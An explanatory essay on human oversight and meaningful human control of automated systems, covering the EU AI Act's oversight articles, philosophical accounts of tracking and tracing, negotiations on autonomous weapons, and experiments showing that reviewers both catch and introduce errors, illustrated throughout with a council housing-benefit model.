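Counting overrides wouldn't show whether an officer overrides the right refusals. An officer who overrode 200 refusals at random would correctly pay about 40 entitled tenants and wrongly pay 160 other people, yet her override rate would look exactly right. To find that out, the council would have to slip some files whose correct answer it already knew into her caseload and check her decisions on them.

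## Human oversight of a whole system

Human oversight is the work of people assigned to monitor a system and intervene in it to reduce the harm it does. Meaningful human involvement concerns a single decision about a single person, and an organisation can have either without the other.

A person can decide every claim without anyone overseeing the model. Suppose twenty officers share the 1,000 claims a year that the council's software marks "refuse", and read every file properly. Each officer gets about 50, perhaps five of them from self-employed tenants, whose irregular incomes the model handles badly. If three of those five are mistakes, a careful officer corrects them but doesn't look for a pattern. Across the office, the model has wrongly marked 60 of 100 self-employed tenants' claims "refuse", but nobody has added up the cases.

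Now suppose the officers investigate a random 100 of the refusals and let the other 900 go out automatically. Instead of spending half an hour on every file, they can spend five hours on each of the 100 and visit the flat. About 200 of the 1,000 tenants are entitled to the money, so the officers should find about 20 mistakes, about six of them among the ten self-employed tenants in the sample. Ten people are too few to prove a pattern, but they give the manager a good reason to have the other 90 self-employed refusals checked, which would turn up about 54 more mistakes.

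That is good oversight, because the council has corrected 74 wrong refusals and knows what to fix in the model. But the 900 refusals sent automatically were still solely automated decisions, and about 126 of the tenants who received them remain wrongly without help with their rent.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and for assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 places duties on the provider (the firm that develops the system), and Article 26 places duties on the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

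Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes this year's amendments, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

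- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

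The list combines a reviewer's power to override one output with an overseer's power to stop the system, and the council could give these powers to different people. Some of the abilities are also easier to check than others. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when an overseer understands a system well enough or recognises automation bias. Awareness of the bias is a weak requirement, because someone who knows about it can still have it.

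Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in a hundred. They will do worse if the same resemblance fools them both, or if the second can see that the first has agreed. EU or national law can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the waiver may remove the second check for the people who most need it.

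A system designed for human oversight still needs suitable people to oversee it, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator.

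A deployer may still know too little about its own system. Suppose the firm that built the council's software used another company's language model to read the payslips. The firm might not be able to find out how that model was trained or where it tends to fail, and so couldn't tell the council. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe this problem in hiring software and warn that it can make it hard for deployers to maintain meaningful oversight.

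Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A council in an EU country that installed its software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before either article applied, although data protection law would cover its decisions throughout.

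### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The Act doesn't define "effectively". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It concludes that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The council's manager has it if she can raise the threshold or halt the refusals. If she can only email the firm, which ignores her, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish this from a real but unattractive option. Suppose the council dismissed nine in ten officers when it bought the software. The manager can still switch it off, but the remaining officers would then have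 to decide 10,000 claims. She has causal power in the strict sense, but tenants will benefit little from it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. The manager doesn't need to understand every calculation in the model, but she needs more than monthly totals of refusals. The results of random investigations, broken down by type of claimant, come much closer to giving her what she needs.

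An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. This includes being able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's attention drifts. A manager who has seen three years of unremarkable figures may also stop reading them closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy.

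Finally, the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. If the manager's promotion depends on cutting losses from fraud, she may have all the data and authority she needs and still prefer not to look for wrong refusals. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that corresponds directly to this condition. Making people answerable can help but can also backfire. An officer who has to file a report every time she overrides the software may let a doubtful refusal stand because she can't put her doubts into words.

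In this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for reducing a risk. Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The conditions are deliberately open about how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because a factory robot and a tool for university admissions require different amounts. They are therefore more useful for working out why oversight is failing than for certifying that it works. An inspector could interview the council's manager, find nothing missing, and still not know whether she would notice a fault.

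### Layers and aims

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework has a task layer, where people and software do the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. One person can have a role in both. An officer works in the task layer when she uses the software's score to decide a claim, and in the oversight layer when she notices that the score is wrong and sets it aside.

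The oversight layer often needs to be divided further, partly because some problems show up in one case and others only over weeks or months. Gaube and colleagues describe real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In one of their worked examples, software scores job applicants from recorded interviews. Poor audio makes the automatic transcript less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager gets a warning about individual recordings, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether the reported problems are unfair. The council could have a similar problem with badly scanned payslips:

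| Oversight | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | An officer | One claim, with a warning if the software had trouble reading a payslip | Set the score aside and decide the claim herself |
| Systemic | The manager | Results of random investigations, by type of claimant | Change the threshold, have the model retrained or stop using it |
| Compliance | A council lawyer | Complaints, and problems that the officer and manager report | Require a correction or halt the refusals |

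When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in the hiring example, they found that dividing the work between two designated overseers could diffuse responsibility. In the council, an officer might notice that self-employed tenants keep getting strange scores and assume that the manager can see this in her figures. If those figures don't record who is self-employed, she won't see the pattern and may take the officers' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

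Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. For example, if the software can't read a tenancy agreement, it passes the claim to an officer. She needs enough time and information to handle it, but she doesn't have to discover the failure herself.

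Errors are harder to detect because the software may give no sign that anything is wrong. The officer has to notice that a score of 85 is based on someone else's payslip, and then decide whether to override it.

The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person corrects the system's errors and leaves its good outputs alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. Suppose the software is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 claims it marks "refuse", and officers who never saw a score would be wrong on 150 of them. Officers who review the software's refusals correct 120 of its mistakes but also overturn 100 correct refusals. That leaves 180 mistakes, fewer than the software would make alone but more than the officers would. If they overturned only 20 correct refusals, 100 mistakes would remain, fewer than either would make alone.

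An organisation should decide which of these it expects before it appoints anyone, since a person who can manage a handover may be bad at finding hidden errors. It should then test whether the person it appoints can do what it expects. The council could run a copy of its software on old claims, introduce a fault that makes it misread weekly wages as monthly ones, and see how long the manager takes to notice. If she takes six months, the council should assume that a real fault would also go unnoticed for six months.

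### When review can loosen

Suppose a state approves a pilot in which a company's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams, and oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions after the prescriptions are issued. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

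The biggest change for patients comes after the 100th patient, when prescriptions start to take effect without a physician considering the case first. A later review may still protect a patient if it happens quickly, because a pharmacist can call her before she has used much of the cream. After the 500th patient, most people will get no review, and their protection will depend on what reviewers learn about the system from the samples.

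A patient count alone shows only how much people have used the system. Judging its safety also requires knowing what the physicians found and how hard they looked. Even if they found no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, since a system with that rate would produce none in 100 patients about 5 per cent of the time. After 500 patients without an unsafe prescription, the corresponding figure is about 0.6 per cent. That rate could be acceptable if the harm were a mild rash, but not if it were a serious injury.

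These figures also assume that the physicians recognise every unsafe prescription. To justify the step at 100, the physicians could choose a treatment for at least some patients before seeing the system's choice, so that agreement reflects their own judgement rather than a quick approval. The company or the state could include a few invented patients who should not get the usual cream, for example because they are pregnant, and count how many the system and the physicians catch. Someone should decide in advance how many errors would keep the pilot at its first stage.

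The step at 500 needs evidence about what happened to the patients. Acne treatments take weeks to work, and a prescription that looked sensible on the day may have irritated someone's skin or treated the wrong condition. The weekly sample also has to be large enough to catch unsafe prescriptions. If the system treats 200 people a week and two get an unsafe prescription, a random sample of 20 will miss both in about four weeks out of five. The pilot should return to an earlier stage after a major software change, because the evidence came from the old version.

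The short list of creams may do more for safety than any of this, because it limits how much harm a bad decision can cause. For the same reason, a good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that reviewers could check stronger drugs less closely. The council would need much stronger evidence before moving from full review to sampling, because it has no comparable limit on harm and a wrong refusal can leave a family without its home.

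### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think that rules like these make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

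1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do what the policies expect of them.
3. So the condition provides little protection, but it makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the screen and not on those who chose the system.

The second step rests on experiments in which people followed bad advice from algorithms and rejected good advice. Green also gives a more general reason to expect oversight to fail. Governments often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which he thinks is harder than predicting from scratch.

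For the third step, Green describes how Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but, when people objected, called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. He finds a similar contradiction in the Wisconsin court ruling that a risk score must not determine a sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He argues that if scores are acceptable only when they make no difference, there is no reason to use them, since they can improve sentences only by changing some. In his view, an agency that expects its staff to often override an algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

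Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight" rather than having governments drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed form of human oversight works. Without this evidence, the agency may not use the algorithm for those decisions. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it can't start using the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the proposal and the proposal has been democratically approved.

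Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss human oversight when few people have said clearly what would make it effective. They read the research as mixed, since in some studies people have caught errors, and designers are finding ways to help them. In one design, the software makes the decision itself when its confidence in a single answer is high and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from, which has improved accuracy on certain tasks. Green accepts that better design could help and says how much is an open question, but he doubts that it will solve the problem.

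The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. That covers the officer reviewing a refusal but not the manager investigating a random sample. The manager's staff can visit the flat and find out who lives there, rather than trying to out-predict the model from the same file, so his point about weaker predictors checking stronger ones applies much less to them. His worry about false reassurance still applies, because a council can cite a manager's dashboard as evidence of oversight just as easily as an officer's signature.

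His alternative has weaknesses too. Councillors can rubber-stamp a 200-page justification as easily as officers can rubber-stamp scores, and a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall on a small group of tenants. Gathering evidence takes time, and if the software would reduce mistakes, people suffer from the old ones while they wait. Models can also get worse as the population changes, so somebody has to keep monitoring them after the vote.

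Despite these problems, Green seems right about who should have to produce the evidence. The council chooses the system, and it can run a trial far more easily than a refused tenant can show that the council's oversight failed. It could have two similar groups of officers decide the same 400 old claims, whose correct answers it knows, and show the score to only one group. Suppose the officers who saw the score refused 30 entitled tenants, the others refused 20, and the score brought no benefit elsewhere. Green's rule would then keep the software out of these decisions. Articles 14 and 26 do not require the council to run this comparison.

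## Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control involves more people than the overseer who watches a running system, including those who designed the system and those who chose where to use it. It applies to the people, software and rules together, and requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to a person who understood it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once launched. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the idea was a central theme of United Nations talks.

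The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped diplomats because governments could endorse it whether they wanted a soldier to approve every attack or thought a commander need only set limits before launch. But engineers can't design a system around a phrase that covers both. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that nobody could derive laws or design rules from the principle without a theory of what it meant, and they tried to provide one.

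### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a strong reason to help a stranger in the street but be unable to go out, so her behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines by treating them as part of the process through which people act.

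Their tracking condition says that a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. If the only good reason to refuse a housing-benefit claim is that the claimant isn't entitled, the test is roughly this:

1. If she were entitled, the system would not refuse her.
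2. If she were not entitled, the system would refuse her, even if other details of her case changed.

A system can give correct answers without being under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software relied on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that works with probabilities can still be under meaningful human control, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

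The system must also change when people's reasons change. If the council decides that money held for a disabled relative no longer counts as savings, but the software still counts it, the software has stopped tracking the council's reasons.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A weapon would fail this condition if its programmers knew its limits but assumed that commanders would answer for its use, while the commanders accepted responsibility but overestimated what it could do. Nobody would then have both kinds of understanding, and the responsibility gap that tracing is meant to close would remain.

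That person need not be there when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car, but she is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

Pressing a button is neither enough nor necessary for meaningful human control. An operator who fires whenever a light comes on would fire whether or not there were children at the target, so her involvement does nothing to make the weapon respond to their presence. If she doesn't know what turns the light on, and the makers assume that she checks, the system also fails the tracing condition.

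Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks a weapon can stay under control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, provided commanders followed a proper procedure for choosing targets, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept his general point but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge whether the weapon can obey the law of war in the place where it will be used, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether anyone could switch it off in time, and a general ordered to consider all this may still be unable to. Wood is more confident that limits set beforehand can keep it clear who is in control and who is responsible.

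### A car, a missile and a rent claim

Suppose a car driving itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour meets something it can't interpret and gives the driver three seconds to take over. It travels about 83 metres in that time. If she was reading, neither she nor the software is responding to the stationary lorry ahead, so tracking fails just as control formally passes to a human. Tracing probably fails as well. The driver may know that she is legally responsible without knowing when the car will hand over control, and the engineers may know that three seconds is too short but think the responsibility is hers.

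The makers could have the car slow down and pull over if the driver doesn't respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that changing the surroundings can help as much as changing the machine. For example, a car that can't cope with cyclists might be under control on a road closed to cyclists.

Control can improve when a machine takes over from a person. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) recounts a thought experiment in which Lucy switches to manual driving on her way home. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back and brakes. This overrides what she is doing but serves her plan to get home alive, as well as other people's reasons for wanting her to stop.

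Meaningful human control is harder to maintain over a warship's missile defence, because a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on the radar at 6 kilometres arrives in 20 seconds. Suppose the system will shoot it down unless an operator vetoes. If she sees only the word "hostile", her veto adds almost nothing, because she would also let the system fire on an airliner with that label. Her veto adds more if she has a separate list of scheduled flights and time to check it. Without her, the system might still be under human control in a stretch of sea closed to civilian aircraft, if the captain who switched it on knew how it misidentifies objects and accepted responsibility for the result, but the captain's knowledge and responsibility would not be enough beside a busy air route.

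At the council, an officer spends thirty seconds on each refusal before signing it. The tenant's two moves and uneven income would have given her a score of 72 whether or not she was entitled to the money, and the officer would have signed either way. If the officer doesn't know how the model goes wrong, and the firm that does know considers every refusal the council's responsibility, the arrangement fails both conditions, even with 1,000 signatures a year.

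Suppose software pays every claim whose documents meet the published rules and sends the rest to an officer for a full check. A manager has tested how often the software misreads payslips, can stop it, and knows she will have to answer for its mistakes. The system could satisfy both conditions even though no person approves the straightforward claims before they are paid. Each of those payments would still be an automated decision in law.

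### Whose reasons?

The theory requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. The council's finance director may want fewer payments, while the officers want fewer complaints and the tenant wants her rent paid.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, wants systems to track good reasons, whether or not those reasons motivate anyone. That stops the finance director's wishes from settling the matter, but it creates two difficulties. First, a good reason may be a reason for everyone, so tracking it wouldn't show whose system it is. Second, people are sometimes entitled to act on bad reasons. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse.

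*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) answers the first difficulty by appealing to roles. A supervisor has reasons to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, so a system that tracks those reasons is tracking her reasons. The benefits manager likewise has a duty to pay entitled tenants, whatever she privately thinks of them. This answer seems right for public officials, whose job is largely to act on other people's claims. It helps less when nobody's role includes looking after an affected person's interests.

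Kozlovski's own objection would remain even if everyone agreed on whose reasons counted. Sometimes the reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equally good, which he calls reasons underdetermination. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't.

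In such cases, the reasons support no single answer for a system to find. Kozlovski examines three proposals for tracking and thinks none solves the problem. The reasons that fail to settle a choice are often good ones. Engineers can rule some reasons out in advance, for example by programming a car to ignore why its passenger wants to go somewhere, but the remaining reasons may still conflict. They can also rank reasons by how closely each bears on the action, but a precise ranking needs a common measure that may not exist.

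Explanations also get worse. If software recommends one patient for an organ because she is younger, a doctor can see that this is a respectable reason but still can't say why it outweighed everything in favour of the other patient.

Kozlovski suggests that software could detect these cases and pass them to a person, though the software would be much less useful if such cases are common. People could instead choose a more precise standard, or commit to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks can create a new reason to take it. He leaves the question of whether these remedies succeed to later work.

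The objection is serious if tracking means finding the single best action, but less serious if a system only has to stay within the range of reasonable actions and follow the choice people make among them. Reasonable councillors could set the threshold for a full check at 70 or 80. Once they choose 70, the software can track that choice, and its behaviour will change if they change their minds.

### Responsible on paper

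The tracing condition may look too easy to satisfy, because the council could name a "responsible officer", give her half a day of training and claim to have met it.

Kozlovski rejects this reading. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver sat inside. Kozlovski argues that simply declaring the driver or an engineer responsible would not have satisfied the tracing condition, because a responsible person needs the right training and a system that allows them to act.

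He also discusses Herbert, an imaginary manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and can't see how it reaches its recommendations. He knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating. On this account, Herbert isn't to blame, he can't explain the discrimination, and the decision doesn't express his values. Listing him in a register of responsible persons wouldn't change this.

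The condition is still loose. It requires only one person "in a position to" understand, and the theory leaves open by design how much understanding is enough. An engineer at the council's supplier might qualify while having no say over how the council uses the score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply in effect that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. A manager who still can't say where the model goes wrong after her half-day course doesn't meet that requirement.

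### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

In *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2024) raises three problems with the popular notion of meaningful human control. Wilson and colleagues list these as compliance, dignity and responsibility, and recognise the same problems in healthcare, finance, driving and aviation.

A system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions for human control and still break the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants and she understands it perfectly, so both conditions are met. They accept this result because they consider control necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. A treaty would therefore need rules about what weapons may attack as well as who controls them.

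The theory is weaker on dignity. A commander could set every limit properly and the weapon could still kill a man whose case no person had considered. One could reply that a person did decide, through a machine. That seems adequate when the target is a missile, but it won't satisfy those who, like the Holy See, think it wrong in itself for a machine to control whether someone lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, instead treat dignity as one of the grounds for human duties of control, alongside the law of war and responsibility.

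A government can always declare a commander responsible, but criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention, so a court may be unable to convict him for something he couldn't foresee. Tracing requires that someone understand the weapon well enough to answer for it before the army uses it.

### What governments have agreed

The United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu. Its own standard, in the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and the larger difference is between judgement and control, since a commander can exercise judgement when ordering an attack without controlling the weapon afterwards.

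In the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a group of governmental experts (GGE) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its drafts avoid the word "meaningful". The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) calls instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether this allows people to exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. Asaro and Roorda disagree on the same question.

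A later draft, from July 2026, came closer to tracking and tracing. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), the draft prohibited using these weapons where people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires, and required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The experts agreed on a set of elements in September, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour of using the group's work as a basis for negotiations. But some disagreement remained about what the agreed wording meant. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the terms "control" and "human judgment" in the final report set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

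Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The convention's members met in November to decide on the proposal. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this work is to run until 2028, with no commitment to a legally binding result. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

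## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The AI Act, data protection law and the draft rules on autonomous weapons all rely on people to notice when a system is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors but also overturn correct outputs, so they can introduce more mistakes than they remove.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose the council's system is right about 95 per cent of its 10,000 claims and makes 500 errors. An officer reviews every claim. She catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the 9,500 correct outputs. The council ends up with fewer errors only if:

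500*d* > 9,500*f*

If she catches 40 per cent of the errors, she corrects 200 claims. For the review to reduce the total number of errors, she must spoil fewer than 200 of the 9,500 correct claims, so *f* must stay below about 2.1 per cent. The limit is lower when the system is more accurate. At 99 per cent accuracy there are only 100 errors, she corrects 40, and *f* must stay below about 0.4 per cent. At three minutes a claim, the review takes 500 hours in either case.

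This calculation assumes that each claim has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong decision always corrects it. It also assumes that all errors do equal harm. In practice, an officer might overturn a wrong refusal but award the wrong amount, and a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong payment.

Whether review helps also depends on where the errors are. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors are wrong refusals, among the 1,000 claims marked "refuse", and the other 300 are mistaken payments spread over 9,000 claims. An officer who reads only the refusals helps if 200*d* is more than 800*f*. If she catches 40 per cent of the wrong refusals, she helps as long as *f* is below 10 per cent, and the work takes 50 hours.

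Real reviewers may find even that difficult. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after planting 26 errors among the scores. The reviewers disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. At those rates, an officer who reviewed all 10,000 claims would correct 220 errors and create 950. If she reviewed only the refusals, she would correct 88 and create 80. Eight fewer errors is a small gain for 50 hours of work, although the 88 corrections would go to families who are owed rent money, while the 80 new errors would be wrong payments. The comparison is rough, because reviewing housing claims differs from checking scores for teaching videos, and a reviewer who disagrees with a score might not change it.

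*Counting the Bandages* (2026) adds the reviewer's time to the calculation. In its example, checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a checker who finds every error saves time overall if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain one. The council's officer, who finds 40 per cent of errors, spends two and a half hours for each one she corrects, even if she introduces none. If the system is 99 per cent accurate, that rises to twelve and a half hours.

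### Doctors and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's suggestions. The researchers said that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its suggestions so that 90 per cent were right in the first ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second ten, 50 per cent in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

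Participants were right 81 per cent of the time in the first set and 58 per cent in the last. They would have done better in the first set by accepting every suggestion. Even if they accepted all the wrong suggestions in that set, they must also have overturned at least 9 per cent of the right ones. In the last set, every suggestion was wrong, and participants rejected a little over half of them, not much more than they would have by tossing a coin.

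Few of them realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 12.5 per cent mentioned it, and 37.5 per cent did when the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the suggestion, and could then revise their answer. This did not improve performance overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to protect participants. In the last set, this group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the suggestion first. The group's initial answers stayed about equally accurate across the sets. From the second set onwards, participants did worse with the system's help than this group did before seeing its suggestions.

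Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. This is plausible, because a doctor who knows she sometimes mishears a murmur can't tell from one disagreement whether she or the AI was wrong, and participants had been told that the AI was nearly always right.

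The last set is hard to interpret because the mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as warned them. Reliability also always fell in the same order, and nobody could examine the patient. But the result from the first set doesn't depend on any of these problems.

### Twenty-seven radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. It was right about all of the first ten, which gave people a reason to trust it, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. The last column below is a calculation that applies the published rates to those 40 images:

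| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70 per cent of the time. The very experienced radiologists were right about as often, and the others would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Radiologists with more experience caught many more errors, but experience made almost no difference to how many correct suggestions they rejected.

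In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and made errors far more often than systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it does not measure how often this happens in a hospital.

### People and systems together

These results fit a larger pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, a system alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with a system's help than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

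The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the system, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the system was better, the combination fell short of the system alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would strengthen Green's objection to having staff check a system that predicts better than they do.

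The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks on them were small, but the new analysis found the same pattern as the 2024 one in an almost entirely different set of studies.

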